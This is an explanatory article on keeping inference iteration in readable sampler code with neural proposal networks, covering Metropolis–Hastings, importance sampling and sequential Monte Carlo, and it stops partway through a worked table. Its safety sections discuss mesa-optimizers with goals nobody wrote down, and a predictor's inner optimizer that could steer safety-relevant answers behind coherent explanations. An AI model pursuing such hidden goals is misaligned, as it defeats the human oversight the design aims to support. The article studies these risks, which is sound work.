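# Neural proposals inside explicit samplers: keeping the iteration of inference outside the network

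## What is an explicit outer loop, and why put inference in one?

Probabilistic inference means working out how likely a statement is, given some evidence. For all but small problems, the exact answer is impractical to compute, so people approximate it. One old family of approximations uses sampling, in which an algorithm tries a long series of candidate explanations, favours the ones that fit the evidence, and keeps a tally. A trained neural network can instead produce an answer from the evidence without a series of trials.

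A hybrid design combines the two. A written-out algorithm does all the repeating and calls a neural network whenever it needs a suggestion for what to try next. The algorithm is the *outer loop*, and the network is the *proposal network*. One reason to build such a hybrid is speed, since good suggestions spare the algorithm many wasted trials. Another reason is AI safety, because if the step-by-step work of inference happens in ordinary code, people can read what the code is searching for and check what it did.

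### The sum behind a posterior

Take a hypothesis h and some evidence e. Before the evidence comes in, h has a *prior* probability P(h). The *likelihood* P(e | h) is the probability of seeing that evidence if h is true. Bayes' rule turns these into the *posterior*, the probability of h once the evidence is in:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

The top of the fraction is usually easy to compute, but P(e), the total probability of the evidence, is hard because it requires a sum over every possible explanation.

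*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet when it rains. Inferring rain from wet grass is harder, because it requires considering everything else that could have wetted the grass. To use invented numbers, suppose it rains on 20% of days and the sprinkler runs on 30%, independently. Rain alone wets the grass 90% of the time, the sprinkler alone 80% of the time, and both together always. With neither, the grass stays dry.

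| Explanation | Prior | Chance of wet grass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.06 | 1 | 0.060 |
| Rain only | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
| Neither | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.378, and the two rows with rain contribute 0.186. So the posterior probability of rain is 0.186 / 0.378, or about 0.49.

Four rows are easy to enumerate, but each additional yes-or-no cause (dew, a burst pipe, a neighbour washing the car) doubles the table. Thirty causes give more than a billion rows, and a hundred give about 10^30. Exact algorithms can skip much of the table when each variable depends directly on only a few others, which is why small or sparse models are manageable, but no known algorithm skips enough to make inference manageable in general.

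### Why a single pass falls short

A fixed-depth network passes each query once through a set number of layers, so two queries of the same length get the same amount of computation, even if one is much harder. There is a short argument that this can't be enough for every query.

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some setting of n yes-or-no variables makes a logical formula F true. No known method solves it in time that grows only polynomially with n. We can turn it into an inference question by flipping a fair coin for each variable, plus one extra coin A. The evidence is that either A came up heads and the other flips satisfy F, or every coin came up tails. If k settings satisfy F, the posterior probability that A is heads is k / (k + 1), which is zero when no setting works and at least one half otherwise. A network that answered such questions even roughly, with an error below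 one quarter, would therefore solve satisfiability. Because the work in a fixed-depth network grows only polynomially with the length of the query, it would do so in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think that is impossible, though the question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

That argument concerns the worst case, and many everyday queries are easy. Bengio and colleagues argue more practically that a network with finite resources cannot compute the most accurate answer to every possible query. They compare the network's immediate output to human intuition, which is quick, not always coherent, and open to manipulation.

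### Training, recurrence, or code

The extra work has to happen somewhere: in training, in recurrence inside the network, or in an outer loop.

*Amortized inference* uses a large amount of computation once, to train a network that then answers each new query in one or a few passes. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, compare this to schooling. A scientist becomes much faster at answering hard questions in her field after two decades of practice, whereas the unamortized approach would be to skip school and work out every answer from scratch.

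How far does such a network fall short of the true posterior? The usual measure is the *KL divergence*. For a true distribution p and an approximation q,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × log( p(x) / q(x) )

with the sum running over all outcomes x. It is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a network gives rain a probability of 0.8 when the posterior is 0.492, the divergence is 0.492 × ln(0.492 / 0.8) + 0.508 × ln(0.508 / 0.2), or about 0.23 nats.

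The order of p and q matters. If the network rules out rain, KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, because q gives zero probability to something that happens about half the time. But KL(q ‖ p) is only ln(1 / 0.508), about 0.68 nats. Training that minimises KL(q ‖ p) can therefore produce a network that ignores half of the good explanations, with only a modest penalty.

*Recurrence* does the extra work inside the network when it answers a query. The network can run the same layers repeatedly on its own internal state or, if it is a language model, write out intermediate steps and read them back. Hard queries can then get more steps than easy ones. But the trained weights, rather than instructions written by a programmer, determine what each step does and often when to stop.

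An *outer loop* puts the repetition in code. In outline:

```
current = any explanation that fits the evidence
repeat N times:
    candidate = proposal_network(current, evidence)      # learned
    score = prior(candidate) * likelihood(evidence, candidate)
    if keep(candidate, current, score):                  # fixed rule
        current = candidate
    write current, candidate, score and decision to the log
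return the share of steps at which current includes rain
```

The scoring line needs only the numerator in Bayes' rule. "Sprinkler only" scores 0.192 and "rain only" scores 0.126, so the first is about one and a half times as probable as the second, whatever the value of P(e). The loop can therefore compare candidates without adding up the billion rows. With a suitable rule for keeping candidates, such as Metropolis–Hastings, the share of steps that include rain approaches 0.49 as N grows.

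This loop is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves randomly from one candidate to the next. Sequential Monte Carlo instead carries many partial candidates forward at once, and tree search explores branching sequences of choices.

In the simplest case, the proposal network is the only learned part, and everything else is readable code. Often, though, the scoring line has to call a network too, because a programmer can write down the prior and likelihood for a sprinkler problem but not for an arbitrary sentence about economics. When a network does the scoring, the loop samples from the distribution that network encodes, including its errors.

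### Goals that nobody wrote down

The safety motive rests on a definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

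Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches over network weights for ones that do well on the training objective. The best weights it finds may implement a search of their own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a trained model a *mesa-optimizer* and the objective of its search the *mesa-objective*. No programmer specifies the mesa-objective, which is just one that happened to produce good results in training. In their toy example, an agent in a maze is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to navigate to doors or to red things, and nobody can tell which until the doors are blue and something else is red.

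Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes the danger as capable systems with goals that people did not choose. His September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, applies the same worry to current agents. He argues that reinforcement learning produces systems that search approximately for the actions most likely to achieve their goals, which are not always explicit, and that larger models trained for longer search better.

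An outer loop searches too, of course. The difference is that its objective is a line in a file. Anyone who can read code can see what counts as a good explanation, and the log shows which candidates came up and what happened to each. A network that does its own iterating offers no such line and no such log. (Whether moving the iteration out leaves less search *inside* the proposal network is a separate question, and a harder one.)

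### What Scientist AI does instead

Bengio's *Superintelligent Agents* proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One component generates theories, and another, the "inference machine", uses them to answer questions. This involves the intractable sum described above, so an outer loop seems like a natural fit.

Bengio and colleagues considered MCMC for that job but rejected it because such methods can be "very slow and inaccurate", citing in particular the difficulty of moving between modes, the separate regions of high probability. An MCMC sampler usually moves by small changes. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well but differ in ten particulars, and every mixture of the two is a million times less probable than either. A sampler that changes one particular at a time will try about a million moves,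 on average, before it takes a first step away from one explanation, and then it will most likely step back. Until it reaches the other explanation, its samples will make the first look nearly certain when the two are equally probable.

So they chose amortized inference, in which a neural network learns to approximate the posterior. The network would be trained with methods such as generative flow networks, which build each candidate piece by piece and learn to produce it with probability proportional to its score. This training also needs only the numerator in Bayes' rule. They argue that amortized inference needs less computation at run time and might generalize better to cases the network has not seen. Bengio and Hu had already argued, more bluntly, that working out each answer from scratch won't scale to hard problems, and had ruled out both MCMC and A*, a classical search algorithm,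 for that reason.

This is a reasonable argument about computation, but it does not show that the network's answers are more accurate on any given query. The 2025 paper claims that the best possible score on the training objective corresponds to exactly the right probabilities, and that more computation brings the network closer to them. MCMC is also guaranteed to converge in the limit. A user who gets a bad answer from MCMC can run the chain for longer on that one question, though this may be hopeless if the chain is stuck, whereas a purely amortized network needs more training.

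The paper also allows extra computation at run time, which it likens to the tree search in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and to the chains of thought that recent language models write. AlphaGo's tree search is an outer loop, in which written-out code explores sequences of moves and networks propose moves and evaluate positions. A chain of thought is instead recurrence, in which the trained model determines where each step goes. The proposal forbids recurrence across queries, so any internal state starts afresh each time, but it allows iteration within a single query.

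Later statements have described the run-time part in more detail without changing the basic choice. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) describes a generator that freely proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a neutral estimator that assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator is held to a high standard of neutrality, as in proof systems where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks a powerful, untrusted prover. An explicit sampler divides trust in much the same way, since a bad proposal need not make the final answer wrong.

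*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest version. Its Predictor is still a neural network, trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior. It can answer directly or use an Explainer, a learned proposal model that suggests a set of statements relevant to the query. The Predictor then evaluates whether those statements are true, and the system averages its answers over several such sets.

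In the wet grass example, the query is whether it rained, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the sprinkler was on", which has probability 2/3 given the wet grass. The probability of rain is 0.24 if the sprinkler was on and 1 if it was off, so the weighted average is 2/3 × 0.24 + 1/3 × 1, which is 0.49 again. Averaging over the statement changes nothing when the Predictor's probabilities are all consistent with one another. It helps when the network is better at the smaller questions than at the original query. The paper's example is a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess from the axioms would.

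This is partly an outer loop, since it proposes, scores and repeats. But both the proposing and the scoring are learned, and the procedure as Bengio and colleagues define it has no step that accepts or rejects a proposal. If the Predictor's probabilities aren't coherent, the average can depend on which statements the Explainer happened to pick. Training penalises this incoherence, but the averaging doesn't correct for it. Explicit code has a larger role elsewhere in the design, where any agency the system needs goes into "explicit, auditable scaffolding code", which decides, for instance, whether to release an answer. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge a remaining concern that an inner optimizer in the Predictor's weights could give coherent explanations and still steer the answers that matter for safety. They argue that this would take many coordinated errors, which are rare among possible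 networks and which training does not reward.

Bengio's description in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, "a neural net with some extra apparatus around it, like chain-of-thought style", fits this picture. In late November, the research page of LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal to build Scientist AI, still presented the generator and the neutral estimator. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, the preference for an amortized network over MCMC in this system rests on general arguments about computation and scaling, without a direct comparison on Scientist AI itself.

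## How does Metropolis–Hastings correct a neural network's proposals?

The outer loop uses a fixed rule, Metropolis–Hastings, to decide whether to keep each candidate. If the loop kept every candidate, its tally would reproduce the network's own distribution, including its mistakes. The rule rejects some candidates at random, with a probability that exactly cancels the network's biases in the long run. Guanyang Wang (2020), in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*, traces the rule to 1953, when Metropolis and colleagues simulated a liquid in equilibrium with its gas. Hastings generalised it in 1970.

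### Deriving the rule

The target probability of a candidate x is p(x), and the network proposes x' with probability q(x' | x) when the chain is at x. The loop accepts that move with probability a(x → x'), which we have to find.

Imagine a huge number of chains running at once, spread over the candidates in proportion to p. In one step, a fraction p(x) q(x' | x) a(x → x') of them moves from x to x'. If the same fraction moves back, for every pair of candidates, then no candidate gains or loses chains, and they stay spread according to p. This condition is *detailed balance*:

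p(x) q(x' | x) a(x → x') = p(x') q(x | x') a(x' → x)

The problem fixes p and the network fixes q, so only the acceptance probabilities are free. If the proposals would send more chains from x to x' than back, the loop can accept every move in the quieter direction and reject enough in the busier one to match. That gives

a(x → x') = min( 1, p(x') q(x | x') / (p(x) q(x' | x)) )

With this choice, both sides of the balance equation equal the smaller of p(x) q(x' | x) and p(x') q(x | x'). This is essentially the whole proof, which Roberts and Rosenthal (2004) write out in four lines in *General State Space Markov Chains and MCMC Algorithms*. A rejected move leaves the chain in place, so it does not affect the balance. Because p enters only as a ratio, the intractable P(e) cancels.

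Suppose a poorly trained network handles the wet grass example by proposing "sprinkler only" 80% of the time, wherever the chain is.

| Explanation | Posterior | Network's proposals | Posterior ÷ proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.159 | 0.10 | 1.59 |
| Rain only | 0.333 | 0.10 | 3.33 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.508 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The network alone puts the probability of rain at 0.20, but the correct value is 0.49. Because the proposals here don't depend on the current state, the acceptance probability is the last column's entry for the new candidate divided by its entry for the old one, capped at 1. The loop therefore always accepts a move from "sprinkler only" to "rain only" and accepts the reverse move 19% of the time. In the long run, about 5% of the chains make each of these moves at each step, and the share with rain is 0.49.

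The derivation does not assume that the network approximates the target well. *Machine Learning and Variational Algorithms for Lattice Field Theory* (2021) describes exactness as "decoupled" from the quality of the approximation, since better training lowers the rejection rate without affecting correctness. This is what makes the method attractive for safety, because we can know which distribution the chain converges to without understanding the network.

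### What the guarantee needs

Detailed balance keeps a chain at the target distribution once it has reached it, but doesn't guarantee that the chain will reach it. Roberts and Rosenthal give a counterexample with three equally probable states. The chain moves at random between states 1 and 2, and stays put if it starts in state 3. The uniform distribution is stationary, but a chain that starts in state 1 never reaches state 3. So the proposals must be able to reach everywhere the target has mass, perhaps over several steps. A network that gives a good explanation exactly zero probability breaks this condition, unless another kind of move can reach that explanation.

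The loop must also be able to compute q in both directions, meaning the probability of proposing the new candidate from the current state and the probability of proposing the current state from the new candidate. The two cancel if proposals are symmetric, but learned proposals seldom are. *Divide-and-Conquer Neural Network Surrogates for Quantum Sampling* (2026), for instance, uses a network to imitate a quantum sampler on constrained optimization problems, and has to evaluate both probabilities because the proposals are generally asymmetric.

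Many networks produce samples without a usable probability. If a proposal program makes internal random choices before it outputs a candidate, the candidate's probability is a sum over every internal path that could have led to it. A language model that reasons before it answers has the same problem. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2018), in *Using probabilistic programs as proposals*, showed that an estimate can replace the exact sum. To score the old candidate, the loop runs the program K times with the output held fixed and averages the probabilities that these runs give to that output. To score the new one, it includes the run that produced the proposal among the K. They proved, for discrete choices, that this leaves the target stationary even with K = 1. A small K can make the sampler less efficient, and an arbitrary estimate would not guarantee stationarity.

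Finally, the network has to stay fixed while the chain runs, or change only under certain conditions. Training it on the samples as they come in can make the chain sample from the wrong distribution, even when every version of the network is valid on its own. For example, suppose two candidates, A and B, are equally probable, and each version of the network proposes switching with the same probability in both directions. If retraining sets that probability to 0.1 whenever the chain is at A and 0.9 whenever it is at B, the chain spends 90% of its time at A instead of half.

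Brofos, Gabrié and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptation of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Sampler with Normalizing Flow Proposals*, give two conditions that together make continued training safe. The changes to the sampler must shrink to nothing (*diminishing adaptation*), and the network must not become arbitrarily bad (*containment*). The first condition holds if the network's parameters converge, which a decreasing learning rate encourages. Containment is harder to establish, because a falling training loss suggests it but doesn't guarantee it. They also show that adaptation can make the samples worse over a finite run, and it is simpler to freeze the network before sampling.

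### Imitating Gibbs updates

The *Gibbs sampler* is an older form of MCMC that redraws one variable at a time from its exact distribution given all the others. It amounts to Metropolis–Hastings with an acceptance probability of 1. Because it changes one variable at a time, it gets stuck when variables are tightly coupled. Redrawing a block of variables together would help, but computing the exact distribution over a large block is about as hard as the original problem.

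Wang, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-Learning MCMC Proposals*, trained networks to approximate these block updates for fragments that recur across many models, such as a patch of a grid or a stretch of a chain. The procedure is:

1. Choose a fragment, and split it into a block to redraw and the surrounding variables to condition on.
2. Generate many versions of it with random parameters, and sample values for all the variables in each.
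3. Train a network to predict the block from the surroundings and the parameters. This minimises KL(p ‖ q), which penalises the network heavily for missing good options.
4. In a new model, find places where the fragment occurs, let the network propose new values there, and accept or reject them with the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

Wang and colleagues' grid network proposed values for nine yes-or-no variables at once, using 14 neighbours. They tested it without further training on 180 grid models, with up to 500 variables, from a 2008 inference competition. In nearly every model, it had less error over 20 minutes than single-variable Gibbs sampling. The advantage was smaller in models with many deterministic relations, where coupling extends beyond nine variables.

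On individual grid models they also ran exact block Gibbs with the same blocks. The exact version was more accurate per sweep, as expected, but each sweep took so much longer that the neural version was more accurate per second. This seems to me the fairest of their comparisons because it isolates the network's contribution, which is a fast approximation to a step that people already knew how to do exactly.

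The results of the other tests were less clear. When the number of clusters was unknown, a sampler using a network trained on problems with at most eight clusters and 60 points mixed faster on larger problems than a hand-designed sampler did. But in an early version the acceptance rate collapsed as the number of points grew, and Wang and colleagues had to reformulate the problem so that the sampler no longer proposed each point's cluster label. In tests on tagging names in news text, sampling larger blocks of variables was slower at first than single-variable Gibbs sampling but generally produced better tags in the end.

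*Accelerating Metropolis-Hastings with Lightweight Inference Compilation* (Liang, Arora and colleagues, 2020) automated the idea for probabilistic programs, in which a user writes a model as code and leaves the inference to the software. The system redraws one variable at a time. It finds the variable's *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of other variables whose values make the rest irrelevant to it, and a graph neural network turns those values into a proposal. The network is trained on data generated by running the user's model forwards. If a variable did not appear in training, the system proposes from the prior.

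Forward simulation samples every mode in proportion to its probability, so the network can learn about modes that are hard for a chain to reach. Liang and colleagues tested this on a target with two separated modes of unequal weight. Three gradient-based samplers, including NUTS, never left the mode they started in. An adaptive random-walk sampler found both modes but gave them equal weight, while the learned proposals recovered the correct weights.

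In another test they added 100 irrelevant variables to a small program and compared their system with an earlier one that reads the program's variables in order. The measure was *effective sample size*, an estimate of how many independent samples a set is worth. From 100 samples their system got 49.75 and the earlier one 10.99, after 44 seconds of training against 472. (The earlier system uses its network for importance sampling rather than MCMC, so the algorithms differ as well as the networks.)

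The gains were smaller on more ordinary statistics problems. In a logistic regression, the system roughly matched NUTS. In a model of treatment effects, it had a higher effective sample size, but NUTS predicted held-out data better. The proposals were also less accurate for observations that were rare in the simulated training data, which is a limitation if those observations are the ones that matter.

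### Networks that undo themselves

Spanbauer, Freer and Mansinghka (2020), in *Deep Involutive Generative Models for Neural MCMC*, avoid computing q altogether by building a network f that is its own inverse. The network takes the current state x and some random numbers v, and each step works as follows:

1. Draw v from a simple known distribution g.
2. Compute (x', v') = f(x, v).
3. Accept x' with probability min(1, p(x') g(v') / (p(x) g(v))).
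4. Throw away the random numbers.

Since applying f twice returns the starting point, the random numbers that would produce the reverse move are v', and their probability is easy to compute. The simplest case is f(x, v) = (x + v, −v), an ordinary random step. The network must also preserve volume, because squeezing many states into a small region would require another correction factor. Spanbauer and colleagues build both properties into the architecture, so training can't break them, and prove that such networks can approximate essentially any continuous proposal mechanism.

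Spanbauer and colleagues tested their sampler on a small problem, a two-dimensional mixture of six Gaussian clusters. It accepted nearly all its proposals, compared with about half of the initial proposals for A-NICE-MC, an earlier neural sampler. A single chain covered all six clusters within 10 steps, whereas Hybrid Monte Carlo, a standard gradient-based method, had not done so after 10,000. However, training compares the chain's output with true samples from the target, which are easy to get for six Gaussians but unavailable in hard problems. Spanbauer and colleagues point to a bootstrapping method for that case and say much more empirical work is needed.

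### Normalizing flows as independent proposals

The designs based on Gibbs sampling change only a few variables at a time. Another option is to propose a complete new candidate every time, ignoring the current one. This requires a network that produces whole candidates with known probabilities, such as a *normalizing flow*. A flow passes random noise through a series of invertible layers and tracks how much each layer stretches or compresses space, which gives the exact density of every sample.

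Albergo, Kanwar and Shanahan (2019), in *Flow-based generative models for Markov chain Monte Carlo in lattice field theory*, applied this to a physics problem, sampling the values of a field at every point of a grid. Near certain parameter values, successive samples from standard samplers become more and more alike, a problem called *critical slowing down*. Albergo and colleagues trained a flow on its own output by minimising KL(q ‖ p), which needs no samples from the target. Since no proposal depends on the last, they generated proposals in bulk, then applied the accept-or-reject rule to them one at a time.

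The experiments used grids from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14, with each flow trained until Metropolis–Hastings accepted 50% or 70% of its proposals. With a million samples per method, the flows' estimates of physical quantities agreed with those from Hybrid Monte Carlo and single-site updates within statistical error. The number of steps needed for a statistically independent sample didn't grow measurably with the grid width L for the flows, while for the standard methods it grew roughly as L^0.3 to L^2, depending on the quantity and the method.

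This result depends on training every flow to the same acceptance rate. The largest grid took about ten times as many training passes as the smallest, and Albergo and colleagues say that the difficulty has moved into the training. They also chose parameters at which the field has a single phase, and left open whether the flows could be trained in the harder case, where it has more than one.

*Flow-based sampling for lattice field theories* (Kanwar, 2024) reviews later extensions to gauge theories and fermions, though full-scale simulation of the strong nuclear force had not yet been achieved. *Neural Transport Nested Sampling* (2026) uses one learned flow both to make independent proposals and to guide local steps. In the local version, the network supplies only a direction and the loop adds Gaussian noise, so the proposal density q is Gaussian. With caching, each step needs one new network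 evaluation.

### How fast an independent sampler converges

With independent proposals, the error in any probability the chain assigns after n steps is at most (1 − 1/M)^n, where M is the largest value of p(x) / q(x) over all candidates. From any state, the chain moves to a candidate y in one step with probability at least p(y) / M, so each step can be treated as drawing an exact sample from the target with probability 1/M. The chance that n steps pass without such a draw is (1 − 1/M)^n.

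Guanyang Wang proved that the worst-case error for continuous problems is exactly (1 − 1/M)^n, and that under some conditions the chain converges at the same rate from every starting point. *Exact Convergence Analysis for Metropolis-Hastings Independence Samplers in Wasserstein Distances* (Brown and Jones, 2021) extended the rate to other measures of distance. Mengersen and Tweedie had already proved that the chain cannot converge at any fixed geometric rate if the ratio has no upper limit.

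The bad wet-grass network has M = 3.33, so the sampler's error shrinks by at least 30% a step and is below 3% after ten steps. That is fast for a network that was so wrong about rain, but it had only three explanations to cover.

Suppose the target has two regions, A and B, each with half the probability. The network matches the target within each region but proposes B only once in 1,000 draws. A chain that starts in A accepts every proposal within A, because p / q is the same throughout that region. The chance that it never visits B is about 90% (0.999^100) over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000. A user who stops after 100 steps will most likely see every proposal accepted and conclude that B has no probability.

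When the network does propose B, the chain accepts, but then it rarely leaves. The ratio is 0.5 in A and 500 in B, so while in B the chain rejects 998 of every 1,000 proposals and stays for about 1,000 steps. These long stays give B its proper half of the samples in the long run. With M = 500, getting the worst-case error below 1% takes about 2,300 steps.

Over a very long run, the chain accepts 50% of proposals on average, the same rate as for some of Albergo and colleagues' flows, but the region it occupies at one step has a correlation of 0.82 with the region it occupies 100 steps later. *Flow-based Nonperturbative Simulation of First-order Phase Transitions* (2024) treats the acceptance rate as the only thing that determines how correlated the samples are, which is too strong if it means the average rate. Albergo and colleagues claimed and proved only that a low average acceptance rate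 implies high correlation. The difference matters most for phase transitions, where the target can have two separate modes.

Training on KL(q ‖ p), as Albergo and colleagues did, can easily produce a network like this, because it penalizes the network only modestly for ignoring half of the target. Brofos and colleagues describe such training as successful for targets with one mode but prone to losing modes otherwise. For a field with two equally probable modes, they instead trained a flow on the chain's own samples and combined its proposals with local moves. They started 20 of 100 chains in one mode and 80 in the other. Chains with only local moves stayed in the mode where they began, while those that also used the flow recovered the equal weights. This partly answers the objection about modes that led Bengio and colleagues to reject MCMC, but Brofos and colleagues had to know where both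 modes were in advance.

An easier precaution is to mix the network with a fixed, broad proposal distribution, which Brofos and colleagues suggest for bounded spaces. If the loop draws from the broad distribution a fraction ε of the time, and the target is never more than M₀ times as dense as that distribution, then M is at most M₀ / ε, however bad the network is. In the two-region example, ε = 0.1 and M₀ = 5 would cut the 2,300 steps to about 230. But M₀ is enormous in large problems. A broad distribution that is too low by a factor of two in each of 100 independent variables has M₀ = 2^100, or about 10^30, and a chain that relied on it would take too long to be practical.

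## How do importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo use learned proposals?

Metropolis–Hastings corrects a network's bias by rejecting some of its proposals. *Importance sampling* keeps every proposal but counts some for more than others. Each candidate x gets an *importance weight*, which is its score divided by the probability q(x) that the network had of proposing it:

w(x) = score(x) / q(x)

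The score is the unnormalized target, such as prior times likelihood. To estimate the probability of rain, the loop adds up the weights of the candidates that include rain and divides by the total weight. This division makes the estimate *self-normalized*.

The poorly trained wet-grass network proposes "sprinkler only" 80% of the time and each of the other two explanations 10% of the time. Suppose ten draws match those proportions exactly.

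| Explanation | Draws | Score | Weight per draw | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 1 | 0.060 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rain only | 1 | 0.126 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Sprinkler only | 8 | 0.192 | 0.24 | 1.92 |

The draws with rain have 1.86 of the total weight of 3.78, which gives the correct answer of 0.49. The average weight is 0.378, which is P(e), the sum that required too much computation to evaluate directly.

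Real draws don't come out in exact proportion. With few draws, the self-normalized estimate is biased, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. With a single draw, the weight cancels out, so the estimate is on average the network's own 0.20. The bias disappears as the number of draws grows.

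The usual measure of how much the weighting has cost is the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

It equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. Here it is 3.78² / 2.41, so the ten draws are worth about 5.9. (Like the acceptance rate, it can look healthy when every draw has missed the same mode.)

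Importance sampling breaks down on long candidates. Suppose the network explains 20 independent wet days and makes the same mistake on each. The weight of a complete explanation is the product of 20 daily weights, so the effective share of the sample falls from 59% for one day to 0.59^20, or about 0.003%, for all 20. A million draws would then have an effective sample size of about 29. More generally, the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with KL(target ‖ proposal), a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis cited in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025).

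### Extend, reweight, resample

*Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) applies the correction after every piece instead of waiting for the end. It carries N partial candidates, called *particles*, and repeats three steps:

1. **Extend.** The network proposes the next piece of each particle, such as the explanation for one more day.
2. **Reweight.** The loop multiplies each particle's weight by γ_t(new) / (γ_{t−1}(old) × q(next piece | old)), where γ_t is a score for candidates with t pieces.
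3. **Resample.** The loop draws N particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to weight, and then makes all the weights equal. If four particles have weights 3, 1, 0 and 0, the first gets three copies on average, the second gets one, and the others disappear.

Copies start out identical but diverge as the network extends them. Many implementations resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of N. In the 20-day example, a loop that resampled every day would correct only one day's error at a time, and the effective sample size would stay near 59% of N.

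The scores γ_1, γ_2 and so on define *intermediate targets*. The last one must match the real target, but the programmer can choose the rest. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019), in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, compare two choices for a model in which one observation arrives at each step. The first scores each observation as it arrives, and the second ignores them all until the final step. Both end at the same posterior, but the first is often more accurate because its early scores reflect how well each particle fits the data.

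An MCMC chain gets more accurate the longer it runs, whereas SMC takes a fixed number of steps, one for each piece, and gets more accurate as N grows. As with Metropolis–Hastings, a bad network makes the method inefficient but doesn't change the answer it converges to, provided the network gives some probability to everything possible under the target.

### Training the network on simulated data

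Paige and Wood (2016), in *Inference Networks for Sequential Monte Carlo in Graphical Models*, train the proposal network before any real data arrive. They need only a model that runs forwards, from hidden causes x to evidence y. They simulate pairs (x, y) and adjust the network to give each x a higher probability given the matching y.

In the wet-grass example, 1,000 simulated days would include about 378 with wet grass, and it would have rained on about 186 of those. A network trained to predict rain on those 378 days will settle near a probability of 0.49. Training doesn't require computing the posterior, because the simulation produces causes and evidence together in the right proportions.

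This training minimises the KL divergence from the posterior to the network, averaged over all the evidence the model might generate:

average over y of KL( p(x | y) ‖ q(x | y) ) = average over (x, y) of [ log p(x | y) − log q(x | y) ]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, so raising log q on simulated pairs lowers the divergence, even though p(x | y) is unknown.

This is the KL(p ‖ q) direction, which penalizes the network for giving too little probability to candidates that are likely under p. It suits importance sampling because weights can scale down a candidate the network proposes too often but can't recover one it never proposes.

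Paige and Wood's hardest test was a model of household electricity use. Twenty devices switch on and off, and the only evidence at each step is a noisy reading of their total consumption. About a million combinations of devices are possible at each step, and many produce the same total. Paige and Wood ran 100 particles for 30 steps and counted how many distinct histories survived the resampling. With proposals drawn from the model's own switching probabilities, the particles collapsed almost immediately to a single history. The learned proposals preserved more histories, though the count still fell over time. In a simpler model of pump failures, SMC with learned proposals gave reasonable estimates of P(e) with as few as five particles.

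Paige and Wood's method has two limitations. First, as they acknowledge, the model must be able to generate data like the data that eventually arrive, because the network trains only on data the model generates. Second, the network in the electricity example received only the previous state and the current reading, so its proposals could account for the evidence so far but not for later readings.

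### The optimal twist function

A *twist function* addresses that second problem by estimating how well the completions of a partial candidate will score. Let p(x) be the probability of a complete candidate under some base model, such as a prior or a language model, and let φ(x) be its final score. The target is p(x) φ(x) / Z, where Z is the normalising constant. With a twist ψ, the intermediate targets are

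γ_t(x_1…x_t) = p(x_1…x_t) × ψ(x_1…x_t)

To find the best ψ, add up the target probability of every complete candidate that begins with x_1…x_t. The total is

p(x_1…x_t) × E[ φ(x) | x_1…x_t ] / Z

where E[ φ(x) | x_1…x_t ] is the average final score when the base model finishes the candidate by itself. If ψ equals that average, each intermediate target matches the final target exactly, as far as the first t pieces are concerned. So the optimal twist, ψ*, is the expected final score given the partial candidate.

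The matching proposal multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next piece by the change in the twist:

q*(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1}) = p(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1}) × ψ*(x_1…x_t) / ψ*(x_1…x_{t−1})

These probabilities add up to 1, because the expected score before a step is the average of the expected scores after it. Putting q* into the reweighting formula makes everything cancel:

p(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1}) × ψ*(x_1…x_t) / ( ψ*(x_1…x_{t−1}) × q*(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1}) ) = 1

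Every particle therefore keeps the same weight at every step. Resampling becomes unnecessary, and even a single particle is an exact sample from the target. But ψ* for an empty candidate is Z, so computing the optimal twist is at least as hard as the original problem. A network that supplied it would have done all the planning internally.

An imperfect twist ψ doesn't change what the sampler converges to as the number of particles grows, as long as ψ never assigns zero to a partial candidate that could have succeeded. The earlier estimates cancel during reweighting, and the last step replaces the final estimate with the true score φ. Errors in ψ increase the number of particles needed.

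### Strings of ones

Suppose the base model generates three fair random bits, and φ is 1 for the string "111" and 0 for every other string. The optimal twist is the chance that the remaining bits all come up 1.

| String so far | Optimal twist | Probability of proposing 1 next |
|---|---|---|
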